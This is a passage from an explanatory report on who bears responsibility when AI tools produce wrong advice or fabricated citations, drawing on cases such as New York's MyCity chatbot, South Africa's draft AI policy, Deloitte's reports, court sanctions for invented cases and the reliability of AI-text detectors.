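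Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had the authority to decide and was doing his job, and nothing in the letter should have alerted Pintarich to a mistake. Kerr saw no difference between this case and one in which an officer dictates a letter, gets back a mistyped version and signs it without checking. He also warned that the requirement of a mental process was quickly becoming outdated, because computers already made many official decisions.

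The one weakness in Pintarich's position was that, between the letter and his payment, the tax office sent him three statements showing a much larger debt. A court that examined his reliance on the letter might have asked why he didn't query them, but no court examined it. He raised contract and estoppel only on appeal, when the judges thought it too late, and the High Court declined to hear the case in October 2018, as The Tax Institute (2018) reports.

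The two approaches give different answers when an officer uses a language model. Suppose a taxpayer asks an office to cancel some interest, and a model drafts a letter that says yes:

| What the officer did | Majority's test | Kerr's test |
|---|---|---|
| Decided to say yes, then approved the letter | A decision | A decision |
| Decided to say no, then skimmed the letter and missed the error | No decision to cancel | A decision |
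| Had no view, but noticed that the letter said yes and approved it | Probably a decision | A decision |
| Had no view, and approved the letter thinking it was a routine acknowledgement | No decision | A decision |

Under the majority's approach, the less attention an officer pays to a letter, the more easily the office can disown it. The taxpayer can't tell how much attention the officer paid, because all four letters are identical. The majority noted that an office would usually need evidence that a letter didn't reflect its conclusion, but the office holds that evidence. The experiments on human review also suggest that such letters won't stay rare, because people often approve drafts without noticing their errors.

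The majority's test could also harm the office. If a model wrongly drafts a refusal and an officer approves it without reading it, the office may not have made a decision and would still have to consider the request.

Australian law limits the risk that, under Kerr's approach, an agency could lose public money because of a fabricated sentence. It sometimes lets an agency treat a legally flawed decision as if it had never made it, though Kerr pointed out that the tax office had chosen not to argue this. Kerr would have required the office to identify a legal error in its decision, whereas the majority let it succeed by proving what one officer hadn't thought about.

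Parliament can pass a statute that removes the need for a human mind in making a decision. Australian social security law has allowed computer programs to make decisions since 2001, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government*. A system that makes administrative decisions under legislation needs express legal authority, according to the federal drafting office's current guidance, *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (OPC, 2026). A 2026 bill on disability support would go further by letting computers make determinations that involve "a state of mind" being formed, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. These provisions cover decisions, so they wouldn't help someone who had only received advice from a government chatbot.

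### The American tax agency's online assistant

Government agencies were using computers to give legal advice long before language models. Blank and Osofsky (2023), in *Automated Agencies*, surveyed the automated guidance of every American federal agency, analysed the most advanced tools and interviewed the officials responsible for them. The tools included Emma, the immigration service's virtual assistant, which had answered more than 35 million inquiries, and the Interactive Tax Assistant of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which asks taxpayers a series of questions before giving an answer. Lawsky explains in *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect* that these tools use what a person enters to choose among texts that staff wrote in advance, rather than composing answers themselves.

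Even so, the answers sometimes departed from the law. Blank and Osofsky found that the tools presented unsettled law as clear and left out exceptions. They call this "simplexity", which means explaining complex law in simple terms without simplifying the law itself or pointing out what the explanation omits.

*Exceptional Cases* (Cauble, 2025) discusses an example in which an employee of a large company asks the tax assistant whether the cost of an MBA is deductible. One of the assistant's questions is whether the expenses relate to a trade, business or employment "already established" when the studies began. The employee has a job and so answers yes, although the legal meaning of "already established" is less obvious. The assistant's final answer first suggests that the cost is deductible, then adds that employees can no longer deduct educational expenses, which a hurried reader could easily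 miss.

In the other example, a student asks whether her college swimming scholarship is taxable. The assistant asks how much of it was payment for services she had to perform. The award letter requires her to stay fit enough to compete and mentions promotional events, so she selects "All". The assistant tells her the scholarship is taxable, which may be wrong. Both errors come from asking a layperson a legal question that looks like a factual one.

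Neither person could rely on the answer to change the tax they owed. The employee would have to pay for the MBA without the deduction, and might face a penalty for claiming it. The student would get no extra time to amend her return if she discovered the error too late. The employee might avoid the penalty by showing "reasonable cause" and "good faith". Cauble thinks reliance on official guidance should count as one factor, but it isn't enough by itself. In *Sadberry v. Commissioner*, the Tax Court rejected a reasonable-cause defence from a lawyer who said he had relied on the instructions for a tax form.

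The burden falls mostly on people without good advisers. A wealthy taxpayer can pay someone to find an exception the assistant leaves out, while others may follow its answer and pay too much. Professional help doesn't always solve the problem, though. When Cauble asked 143 tax preparers which sources they would consult on a client's question, 59% mentioned informal IRS guidance or the agency's website.

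According to Cauble, American agencies have avoided using generative AI for this kind of guidance because it is more likely to depart from the law. New York City used it despite this risk.

### The MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023, under Mayor Eric Adams, to help business owners check the city's rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI platform and drew on information from the city's small-business department. In March 2024, journalists at The Markup and THE CITY reported that it was advising businesses to break the law. Futurism quotes it as answering "yes, you can take a cut of your worker's tips" when asked whether an employer could do so. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that it also suggested landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers, and told shops they could refuse cash, although the city had banned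 them from doing so in 2020. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

The city kept the chatbot online. THE CITY (2024) reported that readers tried their own questions after the first story and got more bad answers. Adams admitted there were problems but promised to fix them and to have "the best chatbot system on the globe". Officials improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take. They also added a warning not to use its responses "as legal or professional advice", although its main purpose was to tell businesses what the law required.

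Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and said it cost around half a million dollars, though building its foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. By 4 February the city had taken it down and posted a notice that its "beta test has ended". The Markup doesn't report that any business was punished for following the chatbot's advice, so the harm is unknown.

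A café owner who had followed the advice would have had little protection. *Richmond* concerns federal money, but New York's courts are also reluctant to hold a city to advice or approvals it gave by mistake. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), the state's highest court let the city revoke part of a building permit it had issued in error, and the developer eventually had to remove twelve storeys from an apartment block.

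The café owner's position also depends on whose rights are at stake. The tips belong to the workers, who gave the owner no advice, so they should not lose money because of the city's mistake. With the ban on refusing cash, however, the city wrote the rule, gave the wrong advice about it and would impose the fine. It could cancel the fine and require the shop to accept cash from then on, with almost no harm to anyone.

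### Public money and the people misled

Chatbots strengthen some of Kennedy's reasons for rejecting estoppel in *Richmond*. A chatbot can repeat one error to everyone who asks, while a specialist who misremembers a rule misleads a few people. If a chatbot misled 10,000 pensioners and each lost as much as Richmond did, estoppel would make the government pay about $40 million that Congress never approved. Marshall's evidence that such claims hadn't drained public funds came from a time when people gave most of the advice. Officials who wanted to evade a statute would also find it easier to change a chatbot's instructions than to persuade thousands of employees to misstate the law.

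Other reasons become weaker. Kennedy worried about imagined claims of bad advice, but a saved conversation can show what the chatbot answered. He also predicted that liability would lead to less advice, which is probably still right. Losing a chatbot like New York's would have been a benefit, though it would be harmful to lose an accurate one, such as the food-benefits chatbot that Gosciak and colleagues tested. The present rule gives an agency little financial reason to find out whether its chatbot is accurate, because the people it misleads bear the loss.

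Relief from penalties avoids most of this conflict. The taxpayer still owes the tax that the legislature imposed, and the government waives only the penalty for a mistake it helped to cause. Blank and Osofsky recommend that people who reasonably relied on automated guidance be able to use that reliance as a defence against penalties, and to download a record of the exchange as proof. American law already provides some of this relief. A 1988 statute requires the IRS to cancel a penalty that results from its wrong written advice, provided the taxpayer asked for the advice in writing and gave accurate information. It is doubtful whether clicking through an online questionnaire counts as asking in writing.

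Blank and Osofsky would bind the agency when someone reasonably relies on what they call unilateral guidance, meaning fixed statements addressed to everyone. They wouldn't extend this to bilateral guidance, which depends on what the user enters, because the agency can't control the user's answers. Cauble objects that the tax assistant counts as unilateral guidance even though it asks questions. Its designers wrote every question and every possible reply, so they could work out in advance what it would tell anyone. She accepts that generative AI is different, because the agency can't predict its answers.

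That distinction protects public funds, but it would leave people least protected when they use the least predictable tool. An agency could reduce the problem by having its chatbot quote approved text on questions with serious consequences, and accepting that people may rely on that text. For complicated cases, the IRS already issues letter rulings, and taxpayers can generally rely on them if they have disclosed all the relevant facts. But these rulings require a detailed legal submission and a fee, so they can't replace a free chatbot.

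Legislatures can also repair the loss directly. In 1981 the Supreme Court refused to help a woman who had missed out on Social Security benefits because she didn't apply in writing after an official wrongly told her she wasn't eligible. Congress responded in 1989 by requiring the Social Security Administration to treat eligible people as having applied on the day it misinformed them, if the misinformation stopped them from applying. A similar rule for tax could give the student with the swimming scholarship more time to amend her return.

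Neither that rule nor relief from penalties would have helped Richmond, who had earned too much to qualify under the statute. Kennedy answered that Congress could pass a private law for him, as it had for servicemen who joined the wrong retirement plan because of bad official advice. But passing a law is a lot of work to recover $3,993, and Congress could hardly do it for every person misled by a chatbot.

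## Tracing fabricated sources in published reports

A published report is usually easier to check than a chatbot's answer because readers can look up the sources it lists. In 2025 and 2026, journalists, academics and opposing lawyers did this and found that governments and consulting firms had cited studies that don't exist. They didn't have the issuers' drafts or prompts, so they could show that a source was false but seldom how it got into the text. Finding that out usually took an admission or an official inquiry.

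### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy for public comment on 10 April 2026, after Cabinet approved it. At least six of the draft's 67 references were fictitious, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. Some named journals that don't exist, and others credited real journals with articles they never published.

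On 24 April, the organisation Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems with the draft. The next day, the news site News24 reported that the draft contained fictitious references. News24 had checked with the journals, and editors of three of them, including *AI & Society*, confirmed that the cited articles had never appeared, TechCentral reports.

According to African Insider, the department at first acknowledged discrepancies but maintained that they didn't affect the policy's substance. On 26 April Malatsi withdrew the draft, calling the failure "not a mere technical issue" (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). In his statement, which appears in Fasken's *The hallucinatory irony of it all* (2026), he said AI-generated citations were the "most plausible explanation". Two days later he said an internal investigation had established that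 staff used AI tools to draw up the draft (Goba, *Malatsi says there'll be consequences for those responsible*, 2026). The department suspended two officials, who later acknowledged that ChatGPT had been used in editing the document. Nobody had disclosed this during the drafting.

Their admission left the origin of the references unclear. On 26 May the department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told a parliamentary committee that officials had translated a document from Chile from Spanish and used it as background material. She called it "the source at which the information emanates" for the references. But when the committee's chair asked whether the policy's false references came from the Chilean document, she wouldn't confirm it while the investigation continued.

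The Chilean document might already have contained invented references, the translation might have garbled real ones, or ChatGPT might have added fake ones during editing. A bad translation could explain why nobody can find a title, but it can't easily explain an article credited to an English-language journal whose editor says the journal never published it. The department could test the first possibility by comparing the two reference lists.

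The two officials, whom the department hasn't named, faced disciplinary hearings. Committee members doubted that these two alone could explain the fabricated sources, since the draft had passed through several stages of review and approval. Malatsi conceded that there was "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that he said in September that his side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback from the first draft onwards. But nobody had questioned the bibliography, as he admitted in the interview that gave *We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography* (Whitehead, 2026) its title. The reviewers had apparently debated the policy's ideas without checking its sources.

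Malatsi also suggested that the failure to disclose AI use, rather than the use itself, had turned a drafting mistake into a credibility problem. Disclosure might have prompted somebody to look up the references. The new draft that the department had planned to publish in January 2027 is now due in March.

### The American funding notices

On 23 June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two notices inviting applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. The notices required applicants to teach "body literacy", roughly an understanding of how a healthy body works, and cited seven articles in support.

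Two counties and two nonprofit organisations sued. Kate Talmor, one of their lawyers, looked up the seven articles and stated in a declaration that she couldn't find five of them as cited. Two "appear to be completely made up", she wrote. The other three had titles similar to those of articles in different journals. Even the real articles didn't support the notices, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). HHS had cited one of them, a study of sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners, for a claim about how adolescents make sexual decisions.

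In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the studies appeared either not to exist or not to support the claims, "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". HHS gave the court no evidence to the contrary, and its lawyers argued that the hearing was too urgent for a full discussion of the merits. Judges know such citations well from lawyers' filings that cite invented cases.

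Cooper based his remark on the errors themselves. His opinion doesn't identify a tool or the person who compiled the notes, so AI use remains a suspicion, though a reasonable one. The evidence that the citations were wrong is much stronger. Crosscheck overstates the ruling when it reports that a judge "found" HHS had built its policy on citations that don't exist. The ruling was preliminary, and only two of the seven articles seem to be wholly invented. Cooper also objected that the policy's requirements were vague and contradicted the evidence, and that HHS hadn't explained why it had changed course.

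The citations still mattered because HHS had little other evidence. The law required three-quarters of the grant money to go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation had proven effective, yet HHS itself acknowledged a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy. Crosscheck points out that the false citations appeared exactly where the law required evidence. This doesn't mean that anyone planted them. A model asked for studies on a subject that has hardly any is more likely to invent some, much as it invents a little-known person's birthday.

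HHS can't repair its decision by finding better studies afterwards, because American courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave at the time. For this reason, Cooper refused to consider a milder version of the policy that government lawyers described at the hearing. HHS would have to make a new decision based on real evidence.

On 19 August, *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred HHS from implementing the policy until a final ruling. It didn't reinstate the grants HHS had already terminated, worth about $67 million according to Common Dreams, because a different court may have sole power over them. The local programmes therefore still had no money. King County, in Washington state, told the court that three years of work on a study would largely go to waste without funding.

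### Deloitte's reports for two governments

In July 2025 the Australian government published a 237-page report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The A$440,000 report cited academic papers that don't exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors.

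Deloitte reviewed the report and confirmed in October that some footnotes and references were wrong. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, the firm disclosed in a revised version that it had used Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that provides OpenAI's models. Deloitte insisted that the corrections didn't affect the report's findings or recommendations, but it had to refund part of its fee.

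A second case came to light within weeks. In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador had released a 526-page report on its shortage of nurses and doctors, having paid Deloitte just under C$1.6 million for it. In November *The Independent*, a local news outlet, found that the report drew conclusions about cost-effectiveness from invented papers and credited real researchers with work they hadn't done. It named Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, as an author of a paper that doesn't exist, and she had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors.

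According to Týden's *Ve zprávě k australskému zákazu sítí pro děti jsou vymyšlené citace* (2026), the provincial government asked Deloitte Canada to check every citation in the report after four turned out to be wrong or nonexistent. The firm said it stood firmly behind its recommendations. It denied using AI to write the report, but said it had "selectively used" AI to support a small number of citations. By late November, nobody had announced a refund.

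Deloitte's statements prove that it used AI on both reports, but not that AI invented the sources. AI very likely did invent them, especially in the Canadian case, where the firm linked its use of AI to citations.

Deloitte's claim that its findings still hold is harder to judge. A recommendation can be sound even if one of its footnotes is false, because the writer may have reached it from interviews or data and added the footnote later. In that case the footnote never supported the recommendation, and readers who trusted it overestimated the evidence. If a conclusion about costs was based on an invented paper, removing the citation leaves a gap in the argument, and the firm has to show what other evidence it had to defend the conclusion.

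### The football match that never took place

Aston Villa, a Birmingham football club, played Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025 with no Maccabi supporters in the ground. West Midlands Police had argued for keeping them out. The force's written risk report to the local safety advisory group, which considers the safety of public events, mentioned an earlier match in Britain between Maccabi and West Ham. That match never took place, according to the police inspectorate, HMICFRS (Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate*).

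Several outsiders examined the police's case. Sky News found discrepancies in how the force had presented evidence from the Amsterdam police about unrest at a Maccabi match in 2024. HMICFRS's *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) records that the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, asked the inspectorate to review the intelligence quickly. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee questioned the chief constable, Craig Guildford, on 6 January 2026.

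Guildford told both the committee and the inspectors that the force hadn't used AI to prepare the report. He soon had to correct this, writing to the committee's chair that the West Ham claim came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. He said he had learned this on a Friday afternoon, while the force was preparing its response to the inspectorate. Colleagues had previously told him the claim came from a Google search. Newswav's *Police chief blames AI for banning Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* quotes his apology, in which he said his earlier belief was "honestly held".

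Someone else from the force had told the inspectors that the claim came from a Copilot search, and called it an "AI hallucination". The cause is better established here than in any of the other cases, because this account and the chief constable's correction agree on both the tool and the error. Harris (2026) reports in *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* that the committee later found Copilot had led to more inaccurate evidence in the police's case.

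Besides the problems with Copilot, Andy Cooke, the chief inspector, found that the force had not engaged enough with the Jewish community before the decision. He saw the force's shortcomings as a sign of weak oversight and too little attention to detail, including at the most senior levels. Mahmood quoted this criticism when she announced on 14 January that she had lost confidence in Guildford (The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has 'no confidence' in police chief* (2026)). Guildford retired that month.

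Further consequences may follow. The Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates complaints against the police in England and Wales, wrote to the committee in August about its investigation of officers, staff and Guildford himself (Home Affairs Committee's *Letter from the Independent Office for Police Conduct* (2026)).

### What the clues can prove

A report on Australia's ban on social media for under-16s contained most of the clues that investigators look for. The Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS), a British organisation, wrote it after a A$3.48 million trial of age-checking technology. Most of the report describes ACCS's own tests, but one chapter cites academic articles about newer methods. In 2026 a submission to a Senate inquiry pointed out at least two suspicious citations, and *The Guardian* then found errors in six.

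An ACCS spokesman first denied any use of AI. After *The Guardian* found four links with data identifying ChatGPT as their source, he admitted that the organisation had used AI to rewrite and shorten some paragraphs, but still denied that it had generated any of the content or citations. AI is suspected, but not confirmed, as the source of the false citations.

Some of the DOIs in the ACCS report's citations led nowhere, and others led to the wrong article. A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a permanent code that anyone can enter on a website to find a publication. A typing error can cause either problem, but someone who mistypes one digit normally still gets the title, author and journal right. When those details are wrong too, a typing error is no longer a good explanation.

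Real authors attached to invented papers are a stronger clue. A model asked for a reference predicts what one on that subject would look like, so it tends to choose names and journals that often appear in the field. The result can convince even an expert, as a paper on nursing by Tomblin Murphy would. A journalist can check it simply by asking the supposed author or the journal's editor. Models also mix up real sources. Legalbrief describes a second South African government document in which some references combined two sources and others gave real titles with the wrong authors and dates.

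Dates can also expose a false reference. ACCS claimed to have viewed one article in March 2025, but one of the article's lead authors told *The Guardian* that it wasn't public until June. He added that "Jamil", whom the report named as the main author, had never been an author.

None of these clues is unique to AI. In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, the researcher Anne-Wil Harzing described a nonexistent paper that hundreds of articles had cited. The citation began as a sample reference in a publisher's instructions for authors. People who copy references without reading the sources can spread a model's inventions in the same way, so a clean-looking false reference may come from someone who never used AI.

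Leftover chatbot markers are the only clue to which tool was used. ChatGPT adds a tag with its name to many of the links it provides, and the tag stays in the address when someone pastes the link into a report. But these tags tend to appear on real sources, because they usually belong to pages the chatbot found by searching the web. ACCS made this point when it argued that its four tagged links were correct. The tags show that somebody used ChatGPT while working on the report, but not that ChatGPT invented the faulty citations elsewhere in it. A stray sentence from the chatbot, such as an offer to shorten the text, is better evidence of how the passage around it was written.

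Even when a reference is clearly fabricated, investigators can seldom trace it to one person. It might come from an official, a contractor, or the writer of a background paper that nobody checked. Different chatbots invent references in much the same style, so the style is little help in identifying which one was used. Staff may not even know that they have used AI, because an ordinary web search can now return a summary written by a model. Someone who honestly reports finding a fact "on Google" may have taken it from one of these summaries.

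The issuer can often settle the question from its chat histories and earlier drafts, if it kept them. Otherwise, the answer depends on what staff remember and are willing to admit. The denials by Guildford and ACCS are a reason not to accept an issuer's first answer without such records, since even a sincere answer can be wrong.

| Text | AI use that the issuer or its staff admitted | What remains suspected |
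|---|---|---|
| South African draft policy | ChatGPT, in editing | How the false references got in |
| HHS funding notices | None | That AI produced the citations |
| Deloitte's Australian report | Azure OpenAI, in preparing the report | That it invented the sources |
| Deloitte's Newfoundland report | AI, to support some citations | That it invented the false ones |
| West Midlands Police risk report | Copilot, for the West Ham match | How many other errors came from Copilot |
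| ACCS age-verification report | AI, in editing | That it produced the false citations |

### How reliable AI-text detectors are

Software that estimates whether a model wrote a text may be a quicker way to check these suspicions, but it can be wrong, even though the best detectors have improved a great deal. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023, after it had recognised only 26% of AI-written texts in the company's tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) reports a test of seven detectors on 91 English-exam essays by non-native speakers, in which the detectors wrongly classed an average of 61% of the essays as AI-written.

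*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) reports much better results with newer products. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on nearly 2,000 human-written passages, such as news articles and reviews, and on AI-written versions of them. Pangram, which Atkinson and O'Bryan used, had near-zero rates of both false alarms and missed AI text. Its rivals did less well, and an open-source detector did badly. The differences grew when the researchers ran the AI text through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to avoid detection. Pangram still caught most of it, while GPTZero, another commercial detector, missed about half or more in most tests. These figures may be out of date, because the models and the detectors have changed since 2025.

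A low error rate on short passages can also become a high one for a long report. Suppose a detector wrongly flags only 0.5% of human-written paragraphs, and its errors are independent of each other. For a report with 200 paragraphs, all written by people, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^200 ≈ 0.63

or 63%. This helps to explain the false alarms that Suvanto and colleagues got on British parliamentary statements from before ChatGPT. A single flagged paragraph in a long government report is weak evidence. Dozens of them would be much stronger, particularly if the same department's older reports produced almost none.

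Even a perfect AI detector couldn't show whether a cited article exists, which is the main question in these cases, because it assesses only the style of the prose. It would correctly classify a paragraph as human-written even if the writer had copied an invented reference into it. It might also correctly flag an accurate paragraph that an official wrote and ChatGPT polished. The South African officials and ACCS both admitted to AI editing, so a positive result on their prose would add little.

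Looking up each reference is more useful, and it helped expose a recent case involving the accounting firm KPMG. In June 2026 GPTZero reported that a 2025 KPMG paper on the benefits of AI contained many invented or faulty sources, and KPMG withdrew it. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, reports that GPTZero also warned of a rise in such citations. GPTZero sells an AI-text detector and benefits when people worry about undetected AI, so its conclusions need independent checking. Anyone can check the citations by searching for an article or writing to its supposed author, but a detector's score is much harder to check because outsiders can't see how the software produced it. The invented sources make it likely that AI had a part in the KPMG paper, but they don't prove it by themselves.

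Software that looks up references makes mistakes too. It may flag a real source as false because no database lists it, as can happen with an old government report or a book chapter. A person has to check those results before accusing anyone. Checking a list of 67 references like South Africa's by hand, at five minutes each, would take less than six hours.

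## Dividing blame among signatory, institution and supplier

A customer with a valid claim over a false statement can usually collect from the institution without learning who made the mistake. The institution then has to decide whether to discipline the signatory, change its own procedures or seek money from the supplier. Most institutions decide this privately. Court filings are an exception, because judges decide publicly who is responsible for an invented citation.

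### What a lawyer promises by signing

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs and files a document represents that it has no improper purpose and that its legal arguments aren't frivolous, as the Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025) explained to the Senate. The lawyer must also make a reasonable inquiry first, so an honest belief that a cited case exists isn't enough to satisfy the rule, even though it would defeat a claim of deceit.

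The promise covers text that someone else produced. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first well-known case, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a brief, and a colleague signed it without checking the cases it cited, several of which didn't exist. The judge made both lawyers and their firm jointly liable for a $5,000 penalty. According to the legal-data company Vaquill (2026), he found bad faith because the two lawyers had avoided learning the truth and then misled the court.

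Judges can hold a signatory responsible for an error without knowing how it arose. A California appeal court ordered the lawyer Fahim Farivar to pay $7,500 over fabricated quotes and misstated cases, reasoning that whoever signs a brief is responsible for its content, whether or not anyone used AI (Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025)).

The best-known count of these cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the researcher Damien Charlotin. It lists decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. The list had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. It had about 712 in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

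Many of the 2,184 entries don't involve a punished lawyer. Vaquill's analysis of the American entries found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. Only 116 of the lawyer entries record a professional sanction, such as a suspension. Among lawyer entries that record a payment of more than a dollar, the median is $3,000, though one Oregon case reached $110,204.38. In 466 of the 587, the tool is listed as unidentified or AI use as only implied. We can't tell from the count how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because nobody knows how many went unchallenged.

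Lawyers who hide the cause of such errors tend to fare worse. In the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), two immigration lawyers had filed briefs with invented cases and quotations. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), the court thought unlicensed brief writers had probably used AI without authorisation, and the lawyers hadn't checked their work. The lawyers later defended the errors as typos. The court fined each $2,500 and suspended them from practising before it for six months, but said it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed the AI use and apologised. In the Oregon case, the judge called it a coverup when the lawyers deleted the fake citations but kept the statements of law those citations had supported.

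Clients can suffer too, because Rule 11 protects a represented client from fines for a lawyer's bad legal arguments but not from losing the case. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge imposed "case-terminating sanctions" over one lawyer's false citations, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. In a Mississippi fee dispute, both sides cited invented cases, and the judge removed all four lawyers (Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*).

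### Firms and supervisors

Except in unusual circumstances, Rule 11 makes a law firm jointly responsible for a violation by one of its lawyers or employees. Courts have also begun to sanction managers for their own failures.

In April 2026 Magistrate Judge Peter Kang fined Lenden Webb, a lawyer in Fresno, California, mainly for failing to supervise a colleague who had filed fabricated citations. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) describes this as rare. The order in *Hill v. Workday* (2026) states that a supervising lawyer should at least read and understand every pleading and check its citations, which is a demanding standard for the head of a busy firm. Charlotin lists the fine as $1,001 and the AI tool as CoCounsel, a product sold to lawyers.

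In other orders, courts try to change how a firm works. A federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and create clear procedures at her firm to prevent further errors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). The Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on the immigration firm. That firm already had a policy against using AI, but evidently no one had looked up the cases. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 requires managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI, but the amount of checking it requires depends on the tool and the task.

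Banning ChatGPT wouldn't be enough, because specialist legal research tools also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading products.

Some judges consider how little time a signatory had. A Delaware magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

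### Two judges and their staff

In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had prepared with AI. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had issued an opinion on 30 June in a securities case against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later, defence lawyers pointed out that the opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they denied making, included quotations that weren't in the decisions it cited for them, and misreported the outcomes of some cited cases, according to a letter to Neals from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee (Grassley (2025)).

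Judge Henry Wingate's order of 20 July temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. In *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, Arrington (2026) reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who weren't parties to the case, quoted four phrases that don't appear in the law, and cited declarations from four people who may not exist.

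Both judges explained themselves that October, after Senator Grassley wrote to them. Neals (2025) wrote that a law-school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to synthesise information from the court's docket. Both said the published text was an early draft that should never have reached the docket because it had not gone through the usual review. Neals blamed "human error" and Wingate blamed "a lapse in human oversight". Each said he had taken appropriate action over the staff member's conduct.

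The intern deserves some blame for breaking the rules, but Neals admitted that he had previously told his staff about the ban on AI only verbally. A bad draft also becomes a court order only when someone issues it, and neither letter explains how an unreviewed draft went out under the judge's name.

Neals then put his ban in writing and strengthened his review process. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft, and staff must attach a printed copy of each cited case. The printing rule takes little effort and exposes invented cases, because staff will find no case to print. It won't reveal a real case that fails to support the argument unless somebody reads the printout.

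Wingate had corrected his original order poorly. His court replaced it with a version backdated to 20 July, refused to restore the original to the docket and called the mistakes "clerical". He later told the Administrative Office that by that he had meant failures to check information, not errors in the core legal reasoning. But the corrected order still cited a case that doesn't exist, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*.

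On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit appeals court cancelled the injunction that Wingate had later granted and ordered the case reassigned to another judge. It called his orders "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". It also criticised his reading of Supreme Court precedents, so the fabrications weren't the only reason. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, notes that the court did not sanction Wingate. The plaintiffs, who hadn't written the faulty order, lost their protection against the law while the case continues.

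The federal courts still have no single policy on AI. Interim guidance from July 2025 recommends that judges and staff verify all AI output, and reminds them that they are accountable for work done with its help. Each of the 94 federal districts sets its own rules, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed 502 federal judges for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), and 112 replied. About a third of respondents allow AI in their chambers and nearly a quarter have no official policy, according to Thomsen's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*.

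### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the people nearest to it can take the blame even though they had little control over it, which protects the system's reputation. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. They then reduced the emergency cooling, which made the accident worse. The operators were easy to blame, although the panel had misled them.

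In a hypothetical housing office, a clerk must approve 300 model-drafted letters a day but has time to check only 150 against the case files. One afternoon the clerk approves a letter that gives a tenant the wrong appeal deadline, and the tenant misses the real one.

The clerk could have caught that error only by leaving other letters unchecked or missing the quota. The clerk could not have checked 300 letters in a day, but the manager could have got them all checked by assigning a second clerk. Elish's idea fits this case well. Disciplining the clerk would leave the next one with the same impossible task.

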